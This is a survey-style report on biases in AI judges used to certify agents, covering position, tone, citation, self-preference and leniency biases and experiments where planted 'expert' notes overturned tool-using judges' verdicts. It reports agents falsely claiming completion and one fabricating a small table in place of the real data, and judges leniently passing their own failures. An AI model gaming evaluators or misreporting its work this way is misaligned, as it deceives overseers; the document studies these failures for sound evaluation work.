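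Results on other tasks are worse. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight judges compare chatbot responses that contained advertising. When the responses swapped places, an average of 31% of verdicts were inconsistent, and the best judge's rate was 24%. Those figures include ordinary random error, so they overstate the effect of order. *BayesJudge* (2026) gives clearer evidence of the direction of the bias. When Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries, 908 of its verdicts depended on the order. It picked the second summary both times in 794 of these and the first both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 order-dependent verdicts and leaned much less toward the second summary. Across the 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the first answer's share of wins differed from an even split by 0.2 to 19.2 percentage points.

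The difficulty of the comparison may explain much of the disagreement. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. Lukassen and colleagues built each pair to have a better answer, whereas choosing between two advertisements is largely a matter of taste. Deciding which of two versions of an agent to release will usually involve comparing answers of similar quality.

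Position bias probably arises from how language models process text. A model processes the prompt in order, so the first answer can influence how it processes the second, but not the reverse. Xu and colleagues cite a method that removes position bias by altering the model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each part of the prompt influences the others. Training and prompt format seem to matter too. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, a new and much cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed verdict and writes no text. All eight had a position bias, with an excess of 8 to 24, although most are adapted from ordinary language models.

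The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders. Suppose agents A and B give equally good answers, and the judge picks whichever comes first 60% of the time. If A always comes first, it wins 60 of 100 comparisons, 10 more than it should. If the tester then repeats the 100 comparisons with B first, A wins only 40, which brings its total to 100 wins out of 200, the correct even split.

The individual verdicts are no better than before. If the judge's two verdicts on a pair are independent, they combine like this:

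| Verdicts in the two orders | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| A wins both times | 24% (0.6 × 0.4) |
| B wins both times | 24% (0.4 × 0.6) |
| The first answer wins both times | 36% (0.6 × 0.6) |
| The second answer wins both times | 16% (0.4 × 0.4) |

The judge names different winners in the two orders on 52% of pairs and the same winner on the other 48%. Because the answers in each pair are equally good, a winner "confirmed" in both orders may have won by chance. Swapping the order also does not correct other biases. For example, a judge that favors the longer answer will favor it in either position.

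For typed decision models, Lukassen and colleagues averaged the probabilities from the two presentation orders. This doubled the computation and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. *DIAL* (2026) treats order as an effect that a statistical model of the comparisons can estimate for each judge and then remove.

### Length and tone

Researchers test for length bias by padding an answer with sentences that repeat what it already says. Early judges tended to reward the padding. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame and IBM built CALM, the collection of bias tests that Lukassen and colleagues adapted. They found that some models gave short answers lower scores than long ones of the same quality.

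The 2026 judges showed the opposite bias, choosing the better answer 10 to 19 percentage points less often when it contained padding. CALM would have missed this because it padded only the worse answer, so a judge that dislikes padding would still choose correctly and look unbiased. Lukassen and colleagues found the bias by padding the better answer as well.

Preference training is a likely source of older judges' bias toward long answers. Developers train chat models to produce answers that people rate highly, often using a reward model, which scores answers during training. People somewhat prefer longer answers, and reward models also score them higher, so a judge could easily learn to treat length as a sign of quality. It is unknown why newer models favor shorter answers, since their training data is not public.

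Tone has a larger effect than length. The researchers used answers that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and the change in tone biased every judge they tested. Nearly all the loss in accuracy came from rewriting the better answer. A typical typed decision model chose the better answer 99% of the time before the rewrite and 42% afterwards.

One could reasonably object that not all of this is bias, because one of the angry answers includes the line, "Do I have to spell it out for you?"

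A customer-service agent that wrote this would deserve a lower mark under many rubrics. The rewrites may also have made some answers less clear. Among the ordinary judges, some rewrites flipped almost every verdict and others almost none, which suggests that GPT-4-Turbo sometimes changed more than the tone. Determining how much of the effect is bias would require human ratings of the same answers.

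### Cited authority

"Authority bias" is named for judges that favored an answer because it cited a source, even an invented one. GPT-3.5 Turbo still does this. The 2026 judges instead chose the better answer 32 to 39 percentage points less often when it had an invented citation.

The judges may be right to penalize these citations. GPT-4-Turbo made them up, and some are absurd, such as a remark about a bird leaving its nest attributed to Nelson Mandela. A careful human reader would also grow suspicious. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that only a test with real citations could show whether the judges penalize those too.

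A judge's suspicion of citations can mislead a tester, even when the suspicion is sensible. When the citation was on the worse answer, a typical typed decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81%. When it was on the better answer, accuracy fell to 41%. In both cases the citation affected the verdict more than the quality of the answers did, and a test with citations only on worse answers would have shown an improvement.

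The 2026 judges are mostly unaffected by claims of popularity, a related cue, but adapting a model for judging can bring this bias back. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, Qwen3.8-27B had an excess of 6, while two typed decision models built on it had 26 and 27. A tester therefore can't assume that a specialized judge is as robust as the model it was built on.

### Self-preference

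Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor output from its own model. Researchers can test for it by counting how often a judge picks its own answers, provided they control for the answers' true quality. Suppose a judge picks its own answer in 70 of 100 comparisons. It may have judged every pair correctly if its answers were better in 70 of them, but if they were better in only 50, it wrongly picked its own answer at least 20 times.

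Researchers have supplied the missing control in several ways. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a "gold" score, a stand-in for true quality, from the score the judge gives its own answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) looks only at wrong answers and compares how often a judge votes for its own with how often it votes for those of a similarly capable model. Hard questions confuse judges regardless of who wrote the answer, and this comparison keeps that confusion from being mistaken for favoritism.

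*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) provides the most useful evidence for certification because its judges graded single outputs against yes-or-no criteria. In one experiment, 12 models wrote code for 177 programming problems and then judged whether each program would pass each of a set of tests. Running the tests gave the correct verdicts. The table shows how often five of the judges wrongly judged that a program would pass a test it failed.

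| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38% | 2% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 20% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6% | 8% |

GPT-5 was the best of the 12 models at programming, so its remaining bugs might be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping programs according to how accurately all 12 judges had graded them. The gap persisted in every group except the easiest. It also persisted when they counted only tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed. On those tests, GPT-5 marked its own failures as passes 5 to 12 times as often as the other model's.

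Some of this apparent favoritism may be repeated error. A model that misreads a problem while writing the code may misread it again while grading, and so approve its own mistake. This does the same harm as favoritism to anyone relying on the verdict.

Self-preference is far from universal among judges. On a test of simpler instructions, such as avoiding commas, only two of the 12 judges showed a statistically clear self-preference. On medical conversations, GPT-5 favored itself by nearly five points out of 100 relative to a panel of judges, while the two Llama judges were harder on their own failures than on other models'. *UDA* (2025) found a wider spread, with judges rating their own answers from 38% below to 90% above other judges' ratings.

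The leading explanation for self-preference is that judges favor familiar text. A language model assigns a high probability to text like its own output. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to the model. If a judge rates predictable text more highly, it will favor its own answers even without knowing who wrote them, and will probably favor those of closely related models too.

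Several findings fit this account. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. Pombal and colleagues found that some judges also favored other models from their own family. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues removed writing style from the comparison by having judges score selections instead of written answers. Self-preference then disappeared when authorship was hidden.

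Other findings don't fit the familiarity account. When Pombal and colleagues measured perplexity directly, it tracked self-preference less well than output length or the judge's ability to recognize its own work did. On the coding problems, when judges recognized a failed output as their own, they were 1.9 times as likely to pass it as they were to pass an unrelated model's failure. When they didn't recognize it, they were 0.7 times as likely. The perplexity estimates were very imprecise, so these findings weaken the familiarity account but don't refute it.

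Chae and colleagues also found that labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labeling it as another model's lowered it, whatever its real source. Familiarity cannot explain this effect, so bias seems to have at least two mechanisms, one based on the text and one based on its attributed author. Removing names from a trace addresses only the second.

### Leniency

A lenient judge passes outputs that should fail. Changing one feature of an output at a time won't reveal this, because the judge's general threshold is too low. To detect leniency, the researcher needs reference labels and has to count errors on good and bad outputs separately.

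In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) at the National University of Singapore took 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students and had 14 models write feedback to help the students fix them. The same 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models, and labeling five of these sets took about 200 hours.

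Most judges recognized over 96% of the correct feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of incorrect feedback, 53.5%, but recognized the smallest share of correct feedback, 83.8%. Models that were good at writing feedback were not always good at checking it.

Ordinary accuracy figures don't show how often a judge misses incorrect feedback, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was wrong. Of 1,000 pieces, 925 would be correct and 75 incorrect. A judge that recognizes 96% of the correct pieces and catches 25% of the incorrect ones gets 907 right, for an accuracy of 91%, while a judge that passes everything without reading it gets 925 right, or 92.5%.

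Leniency also narrows the differences between agents' recorded pass rates. With the same two error rates, an agent that truly passes 95% of its runs would get a recorded pass rate of 95%, and one that truly passes 75% would get 91% (96% of its good runs plus 75% of its bad ones). The second agent fails five times as often, but its recorded pass rate is only four points lower.

A majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19% of the incorrect feedback, since most of them were lenient on the same items. Jain and colleagues caught 31% with a veto, which rejected feedback if at least four judges objected, and still recognized 95.5% of the correct feedback. The veto's estimates of the six models' overall success rates were off by at most 2.8 percentage points, partly because false fails offset false passes. A statistical correction that used human labels for five models cut the largest error to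 1.2 points.

The study does not establish why judges are lenient. One plausible reason is that they pass feedback by default when they find no errors in it. To reject a piece of feedback, the judge has to work out what the program does, what the student intended and whether the suggested fix would work. If it gets any of these wrong, it may miss the error and pass the feedback.

The 25% figure comes from one task and from models that are now old, so it should not be generalized to other judges. In Pombal and colleagues' coding experiment, GPT-5 wrongly passed 2% of unrelated models' failures, while Llama 4 Scout passed 68%. On the simpler instructions, GPT-5 wrongly passed 15% and the smallest Gemma model 96%. The judge's prompt also affects its scores. When Xu and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to be very strict, its average score fell from about 8.5 out of 10 to about 5.5. Testers therefore have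 to measure leniency for the particular judge, prompt and task they use.

### Inside a biased judge

All the experiments so far examine only the judge's inputs and outputs, but Xu and colleagues also looked at what happens inside the judge. They began with 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and one answer to each, then made favorable and unfavorable versions of every answer using seven kinds of cue: the supposed source, length, other reviewers' opinions, citations, tone, claims about careful revision, and the author's social identity. Judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 10.

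Across seven judges, unfavorable cues lowered the average score by 0.36 to 0.94 points, while favorable cues raised it by no more than 0.24. Some favorable cues lowered scores. Llama-3.1-8B, the main judge in the study, scored answers lower when a note said that other reviewers approved of them.

Xu and colleagues then looked at the internal activity behind these scores. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The researchers recorded the point for each original answer and for its edited version, just before the judge produced its score. The difference between the two points is an arrow, with a length and a direction.

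For each kind of cue, the arrows from the originals to their edited versions tended to point in similar directions. The originals sat close together, most edited versions lay some distance away, and the separation became clearer in the later layers. Three to five directions captured most of the displacement for each cue. The researchers found these directions using cases where the cue had clearly changed the score, and several statistical methods produced broadly similar results.

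To test whether the direction causes biased scores or only accompanies them, Xu and colleagues added it to the judge's activity while the judge scored an unedited answer. The score shifted as if the cue had been there. For unfavorable reviewer opinions, scores moved by 3.4 points, compared with 0.3 for a random direction of the same strength. Across six cues, the bias direction had roughly 6 to 11 times the effect of a random one. Using the direction for a different cue had an intermediate effect, which suggests that the biases share some internal mechanisms but are also partly distinct.

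Subtracting the direction while the judge scored an edited answer had the reverse effect, closing 52% to 62% of the gap between the biased and original scores in the three cases tested. The direction therefore influences the score. The 3.4-point shift overstates how much bias occurs naturally, because the researchers pushed the judge nearly as hard as they could while still getting usable scores. The written cue itself moved scores by 1.7 points.

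Internal activity could also warn of a biased score. On three benchmarks the researchers had kept out of the analysis, a simple measure of activity along the bias directions was 82% accurate at telling an answer whose score would drop from one whose score would not. A language model that saw only the text was 63% accurate, and guessing would give 50%.

It is less certain how far the result generalizes. All seven judges showed the lopsided response to unfavorable cues, but Xu and colleagues examined the internals of only three, all open models of modest size (8 to 14 billion parameters). On a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, the bias directions in different models matched at 0.47 to 0.62, compared with over 0.91 for repeated estimates within one model. A correction built for one judge would therefore work less well on another, and testers who use a commercial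 provider's judge usually can't see its internal activity. The study also doesn't cover position bias, self-preference or leniency, and the answers it uses are short replies to benchmark questions, not agent traces.

### Grading one trace as pass or fail

A certifier who grades one trace at a time has no second answer to compare it with, so the usual position bias cannot arise. A milder form can still come from the order of the score options and criteria in the rubric. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines this bias and counters it by rotating the options and criteria so that each appears equally often in each position.

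Leniency is the most important bias when a judge evaluates a single trace, because every failure the judge overlooks becomes a false pass. When a judge compares two answers, equal leniency toward both cancels out, so it can still pick the better one.

Self-preference matters when the judge and the agent run on the same model or closely related models. Pombal and colleagues found that it was much weaker in pass-or-fail grading than in direct comparisons, but GPT-5's coding verdicts show that it can still be severe. Using judges from several model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. If the developer moves the agent to a new model during the certificate's one-year term, the match between judge and agent can also change.

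Length, tone and citations can also affect how a judge scores a single trace. Lukassen and colleagues' figures come entirely from comparisons, so they may not apply to traces judged alone. Xu and colleagues had judges score answers one at a time, and their results suggest that such cues cause more false fails than false passes, mainly among runs that score close to the pass mark.

Agent traces also contain other people's words, such as those of the angry customer in the refund scenario. If anger anywhere in the trace lowers the judge's score, an agent could lose marks because the customer was angry. These experiments changed only the answers under evaluation, so whether this happens is still unknown.

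## Bias in judges that use tools to check an agent's work

Tools look like a remedy for bias because they let a judge check an agent's claims. The argument has three premises: tools let a judge gather evidence missing from the trace, this evidence settles whether the agent did its job, and a judge that has settled the question from evidence has no reason to be swayed by tone, authority or anything else that should not count.

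Recent experiments support the claims that tool-using judges gather evidence well and that this evidence only partly settles the question. The first substantial test of the claim that these judges resist bias counted against it.

### What tools add

The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from a company that builds computer-operating agents, gives an example of how much a trace can leave out. An agent has to export a document as a PDF. The trace can show that the agent gave the export command, and the folder can show that a file exists. The judge has to open the file and compare it with the source to find out whether the contents are right.

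*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 516 traces of agents searching the web, managing files and databases, and using office software, and had the same models judge them with and without tools. It scored the judges by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a judge recognizes most successful runs and passes few failed ones. Tools raised GPT-5 mini from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. They added 25 to 31 points for presentations but only 2 to 6 for databases. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, so a stronger model can also make up for not having them.

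In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared a judge that only viewed the record of a run with one that could also inspect the device afterwards. The table shows how many failed runs each judge passed, because these false passes are more informative to a certifier than F1.

| Tasks | Judge that only views the record | Tool-using judge | Runs the tool-using judge left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
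| Phone apps | 15.4% | 7.7% | 18% |
| Desktop software | 27.9% | 13.9% | 22% |
| Scientific software | 24.8% | 5.4% | 30% |

Some of the improvement comes from caution, because the tool-using judge could leave a run undecided, which the researchers counted as a fail, while the other judge had to decide every time. But the tool-using judge also rejected about 80% of the cases in which an agent falsely reported that it had finished. It probably helped that the judge's rules let it use an agent's own message to decide where to look, but not accept that message alone as proof that the agent met a requirement.

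A judge that inspects the environment can still miss harm and raise false alarms. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compares a judge given only the trace with one given only tools for inspecting the environment. Of 127 runs in which the agent had done harm, the inspecting judge caught 99 and the reading judge 76, and both missed 18. In one of those 18, the agent had deleted files. The inspecting judge couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed, and the reading judge missed the harm even though the trace contained the deletion command. In 86 harmless runs, the inspecting judge raised 14 false alarms and the reading judge 6.

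A judge that has tools may still lack the right ones. In *OpenComputer* (2026), fixed checks matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a judge that could request extra screenshots matched them on 95. The fixed checks read the application's internal state directly, which the judge could not do.

### A false note from an expert

In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), Brown, Pahwa and colleagues at the University of Utah and Amazon tested whether judges with good access to evidence still show confirmation bias, the tendency to favor a conclusion already given. Judges that only read are known to respond to claims of authority, and the researchers wanted to know whether judges that can check those claims do too.

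The four judges were Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, and the open models Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge graded about 980 runs from five datasets. Three came from Shi and colleagues' collection and covered Postgres databases, file management and web searches. The other two were Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). The judges received the full trace of each run and could run code, query the database or open files, depending on the task. Most of the reference labels came from deterministic checks such as test suites.

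Each judge first graded a run three times with no note, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a note that contradicted this verdict without giving any evidence, and had the judge grade the run three more times. If the judge had passed the run, the note said that a domain expert had reviewed it and was confident that the agent had left some requirements unmet. If the judge had failed the run, it said the expert was confident that the agent had met them all.

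The main measure is the harmful flip rate:

harmful flip rate = (runs judged correctly without the note but wrongly with it) ÷ (runs judged correctly without the note)

On the database tasks, for example, Opus 4.7 judged 61 runs correctly without the note. With the note, it got 29 of those runs wrong, a harmful flip rate of 48%. The rate excludes runs that the judge got wrong without the note.

| Tasks | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B |
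|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 48% | 26% | 77% | 48% |
| File management | 40% | 10% | 57% | 29% |
| Web searches | 36% | 27% | 14% | 6% |
| Command line | 39% | 18% | 33% | 14% |
| Software repair | 37% | 3% | 12% | 36% |
| Average of the five | 40% | 17% | 39% | 27% |

Brown and colleagues report that the note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. That figure matches the average for Opus 4.7, the worst-affected judge. Individual results range from 3% to 77%, though the 77% comes from only 47 runs.

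Without notes, Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the four judges, at 76.3% of runs. If misleading notes accompany exactly the runs it would have judged correctly without them, its accuracy drops to 47.0%, the lowest of the four. Sonnet 4.6 drops only from 74.7% to 66.8% in the same case. Part of Sonnet's advantage may be self-preference, because Sonnet 4.6 also produced the traces in the command-line and software-repair datasets, which supply most of the runs.

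Some of these flips would have happened by chance without a note, but the researchers did not grade a second batch without the note to see how many. Chance could explain much of a 3% rate but is unlikely to explain rates of 40%. The study shows that judges with tools still have plenty of bias, but it cannot show whether tools weaken that bias, because it did not give the same notes to judges without tools.

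The spread between datasets is harder to explain. Brown and colleagues suggest that a note has less influence where a test suite can show whether the work is correct, as in software repair. The results for Sonnet and Qwen fit this explanation, but GPT-OSS-120B was six times as likely to flip on software repair as on web searches. The researchers did not measure how easy each task was to check.

### Which notes had the most effect

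To find out which features of the note influenced the judge, Brown and colleagues rewrote it one feature at a time. They gave Sonnet 4.6 failed runs and a list of seven or nine kinds of error, and asked which ones the agent had made, because a pass-or-fail verdict would have been too coarse to measure the effect of each change. They then added a note about all the errors on the list and measured how many more the judge marked, as a share of those it had left unmarked without the note. For example, if the judge marked two of seven errors without the note and five with it, it marked three of the remaining five, so the effect is 60%.

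The largest difference was between asserting something and asking the judge to check it. A note that said the run contained the errors had an effect of 65%, while one that said a reviewer had flagged them and the judge should verify them had an effect of 22%. Other features mattered too:

| Feature | Stronger version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the claim | Domain expert, 80% | Earlier AI judge, 38% |
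| Confidence | "Definitely", 62% | "Possibly", 22% |
| Place in the prompt | Judge's main instructions, 77% | Message inside the trace, 43% |

A claim with no named source still had an effect of 62%, so most of the effect seems to come from the claim itself. These results cover one judge and have no reference labels for the individual errors, so some of the additional errors the judge marked may have been real.

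Whether the note claimed success or failure also mattered. For this comparison, the researchers returned to pass-or-fail verdicts and combined all four judges. On four of the five datasets, notes claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming success. On web searches, they overturned 53%, compared with 14% for notes claiming success. Notes claiming success are the greater concern for a certificate's reader because they produce false passes. Software repair was the one dataset where they overturned more correct verdicts, at 36% compared with 21%. Brown and colleagues suggest this may be because the judges had seen the popular benchmark in training and because passing tests in the traces made it harder to persuade a judge to reverse a pass.

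### Three ways to reach the wrong verdict

In one database task, the agent had to move 200 customer records into an existing table. Without the note, the judge counted the new rows, confirmed that their ID numbers ran from 60 to 259, checked two fields that had to hold specific values, and looked up several customers by name or email. It passed the run with a confidence of 0.99.

When given a note that an expert had verified the agent's failure, the judge ran much the same queries and again found all 200 rows with the correct values. It ran a few more queries to try to reconcile the data with the expert's claim, and found nothing wrong. In its final reasoning, it wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, then added, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." It marked the run as a failure with a confidence of 0.70 and listed the expert's opinion among its evidence.

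Brown and colleagues call this **over-trust**, in which the judge investigates, reaches the right conclusion and then reverses it to agree with the note. They distinguish it from two other failures.

In **hallucination**, the judge invents support for the note. One agent had sorted nine files into folders by size, and the judge confirmed that every file was in the right place. The judge then failed the run because it decided that the agent had worked in a backup folder instead of the real one, even though a command it had just executed showed that this was the folder under evaluation.

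In **under-investigation**, the judge stops looking too early. An agent had to analyze a company database of about 300,000 employees, but it made up a table of 12 employees and analyzed that instead. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables, found the substitution and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With a note saying that the work was complete, the judge looked only at the 12-row table and scored the work 95. It noticed that the agent seemed to have created the data itself, but called this a minor concern. A certifier would probably worry most about this case, because the note kept the judge from recognizing a serious failure.

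Over-trust accounted for 75% of the Opus judge's harmful flips and 67% of the Sonnet judge's. Under-investigation accounted for only 11% of the two Claude judges' combined harmful flips, and hallucination for most of the rest. The two open models' failures were spread more evenly across the three types.

Brown and colleagues call the Opus judge Opus 4.7 in their methods and main results, but Opus 4.6 in two passages about the failure types. Opus 4.7 is more likely, because they cite documentation only for that version and describe a setting that the judge would not accept. However, the 75% could still be Opus 4.6's result.

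Three AI models classified the failures by comparing each judge's runs with and without the note and voting on the type. One of the three was Opus 4.7, which also broke ties, so it helped classify its own mistakes. To check the classification, three people independently labeled 97 of the flips, and the models agreed with the human majority on 74%. The people found hallucination in 9 cases and the models in 26, so the study probably overstates how often judges invented support. Both groups found over-trust most often. Both relied on what the judges did and wrote, but a judge's written reasons may not be what determined its verdict.

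### Whether more checking helps

In Brown and colleagues' tests with misleading notes, the two Claude judges flipped more often on the runs where they took more turns (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23), while the two open models flipped less often (−0.27 and −0.12). Shi and colleagues found that a larger allowance of turns improved judges' scores, but their tests had no misleading notes.

These relationships are weak. A correlation of 0.2 means the number of turns accounts for about 4% of the variation in flips. The judges also chose how long to look, and an ambiguous run could lead to both more checks and more deference. In the database migration, the conflict between the note and the data seems to have prompted the extra queries. The results therefore don't show that checking makes a judge more biased, but they do mean that a long list of checks is poor evidence that a Claude judge resisted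 a note.

The material a judge receives can also change how much it checks. Setia and colleagues ran the same judge on the same 150 runs, with tools alone and with tools plus the trace. The judge averaged 24.1 tool calls per run with tools alone and 12.6 when it also had the trace. The model, tools and budget were identical, so the trace itself seems to have reduced the checking.

Setia and colleagues therefore recommend using one judge to read the trace and another to inspect the environment, and flagging a run if either finds harm. On the dataset with the clearest difference, the two judges together caught 77% of the harmful runs, while one judge with both kinds of access caught 69%. The pair also raised 15 false alarms in 86 harmless runs and cost about 1.7 times as much as the single judge.

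### Warnings and checklists

Brown and colleagues tried four ways of protecting Sonnet 4.6 from the note. They measured harmful flips and also helpful ones, where the note corrects a verdict the judge would have got wrong.

| Protection | Harmful flip rate | Helpful flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Page of guidance drawn from the judge's past mistakes | 8% | 13% |
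| Checklist requiring specific evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
| Second review of every fail verdict | 16% | 29% |

The checklist's poor result fits the pattern of over-trust. The judge in the migration example could already cite evidence for every requirement, so asking for more evidence would not have helped. The one-line warning worked best and took almost no effort to add. It may work less well in practice, because the researchers wrote it knowing what kind of note it had to counter.

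The warning also removed more than half of the helpful flips, which Brown and colleagues regard as a serious drawback. Suppose a judge gets 750 of 1,000 runs right on its own, and every run carries a note that contradicts the judge's verdict. At the rates in the table, without the warning, the notes change 135 correct verdicts to wrong ones and 75 wrong verdicts to correct ones, leaving 690 correct. With the warning, those numbers fall to about 38 and 30, leaving about 742 correct, so the warning is clearly worth having under these conditions.

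A judge that simply adopts an expert's opinion adds nothing to it, and a certifier who counts both verdicts counts one opinion twice. Ignoring the notes would still waste good information if they came from careful experts who were nearly always right. Across all four judges, only about a third of the helpful flips came from better investigation. In one of these, a website had blocked access to a page that an agent cited. Without the note, the judge assumed that the agent's claim was correct, but with the note, it found an archived copy that showed the claim was false. In most of the other helpful flips, the judge either deferred to a note that happened to be right or reinterpreted evidence it already had.

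### Earlier verdicts in ordinary audits

Weaker versions of the notes that Brown and colleagues planted to measure bias can easily enter a judge's prompt, even if few testers would deliberately tell a judge that an expert has already decided the case. A human reviewer may leave a comment on a trace. A cheap model may screen thousands of runs and label the suspicious ones before a better judge sees them. A rubric may describe the failure its writer expects to find.

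Even an offhand remark can change a judge's verdict. The researchers also tried a note from someone who admitted to only skimming the run and thought the agent "might not have fully completed the task". It overturned an average of 11% of correct verdicts, compared with 31% for the confident expert's note. Random variation probably accounts for a larger share of the 11%, but both figures are averages across every judge and dataset.

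Retesting, which is routine under AIUC-1, can also introduce bias. If a tester uses AI judges to grade retests and labels a trace as a second attempt at a failed scenario, the judge grades the new run with the earlier failure in its input.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) studied labels of this kind with judges that had no tools. The researchers told eight models that each of 20 fixed texts was a revision with a previous score below the pass mark. The previous scores were random, so they contained no information about quality. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average than they did without the label. The share of passes fell by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 for GPT-4.1, but hardly changed for Llama 3.3 70B. An agent that had fixed its faults could likewise fail a retest because the judge was told that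 it had failed before.

They also tested labels from an industrial classification system, using human verdicts as the reference. Wrong earlier labels turned about 10% of correct judgments into errors and prevented 48% of error corrections. A warning to disregard the earlier information improved accuracy in this test but did not reduce the overall effect on scores in the experiment with the texts. Brown and colleagues' one-line warning may therefore not work for other judges and tasks.

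Keeping earlier verdicts out of the prompt is a more dependable precaution. When Sun and colleagues' system grades a recorded run, it makes a quick initial judgment but withholds it from the more thorough checks that follow. A certifier could treat a reviewer's comments the same way, by having the judge grade the run without seeing them, then comparing its verdict with the reviewer's and sending disagreements to a person.

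The agent's own claims are harder to keep from the judge. Its closing message to a customer may say that everything is done, and the judge has to read that message to decide whether it was honest. Brown and colleagues' note had a weaker effect inside the trace than in the judge's instructions, but the effect was still substantial. For the refund agent, a tester could have one judge check the payment database and the manager's queue without seeing the trace, before a second judge compares the results with what the agent told the customer.

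## Whether a verdict measures what is being certified

A judge could ignore length, tone and experts' notes, return the same verdict each time it grades the same run, and still be useless for certification. Suppose a certificate covers unauthorized refunds, but the judge in effect grades whether the customer left satisfied. The two criteria lead to the same verdict on most runs, because most customers ask for something the policy allows. They differ when the agent refunds an angry customer $240 without approval, which is the case the certificate is supposed to cover.

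The judge in this example isn't valid, because it measures the wrong property. A judge is valid only for a particular property and kind of run, so the same judge may be valid for politeness but not for authorization.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a test with two conditions. The verdict must stay the same when an edit leaves the property unchanged, and it must change when an edit alters the property enough to change the correct verdict. Bias research mostly tests the first condition, which a judge could meet perfectly by passing everything.

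The researchers tried this on scientific claims, asking seven judges whether a claim went further than its evidence. Some edits changed only the format, the register or the order of clauses. Others made the claim too strong, for example by removing "may" or by extending a result from one river basin to all basins, and three people checked that they did. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. Removing a hedge changed just 21% of verdicts. These were short written claims, so the rate for agents' traces could be quite different, but the same test is easy to apply to them. For example, the verdict on a good refund trace should stay the same when the trace is reformatted and change when the manager's approval is deleted.

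### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

The usual evidence for a judge's validity is its rate of agreement with people. Like the accuracy of Jain and colleagues' lenient judges, this can look high simply because most runs deserve a pass. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two graders would agree if each kept its own pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. If both pass 90% of runs, they would both pass 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail 1% (0.1 × 0.1) by chance, so they would agree on 82%. The table shows a judge and a human expert grading 100 runs from each of two hypothetical agents.

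| | Agent that rarely fails | Agent that often fails |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the run | 82 | 42 |
| Both fail the run | 2 | 42 |
| Only the judge passes it | 8 | 8 |
| Only the expert passes it | 8 | 8 |
| Observed agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |

The judge makes 16 errors in each column, but it misses eight of the ten failures by the agent that rarely fails. An agent that applies for a certificate will probably also fail rarely.

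Kappa is still a single number and can hide a failure on one kind of case. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), an automated judge and a human rater each assigned one of several labels to 105 responses. They agreed on 68.6%, with a kappa of 0.56, which many researchers would accept. The judge agreed with the rater on 35 of the 38 responses the rater called compliance, but on only 5 of the 27 the rater called "safe help".

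### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes measured agreement, consistency and bias for 21 judges, using about 541,000 judgments on paired answers from three public benchmarks. MT-Bench records which answer people preferred, JudgeBench has objectively correct verdicts, and RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one.

On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people's choices 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51, the highest of the 21 judges. For all 21, kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement (counting a kappa of 0.51 as 51 points). The average gap was 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

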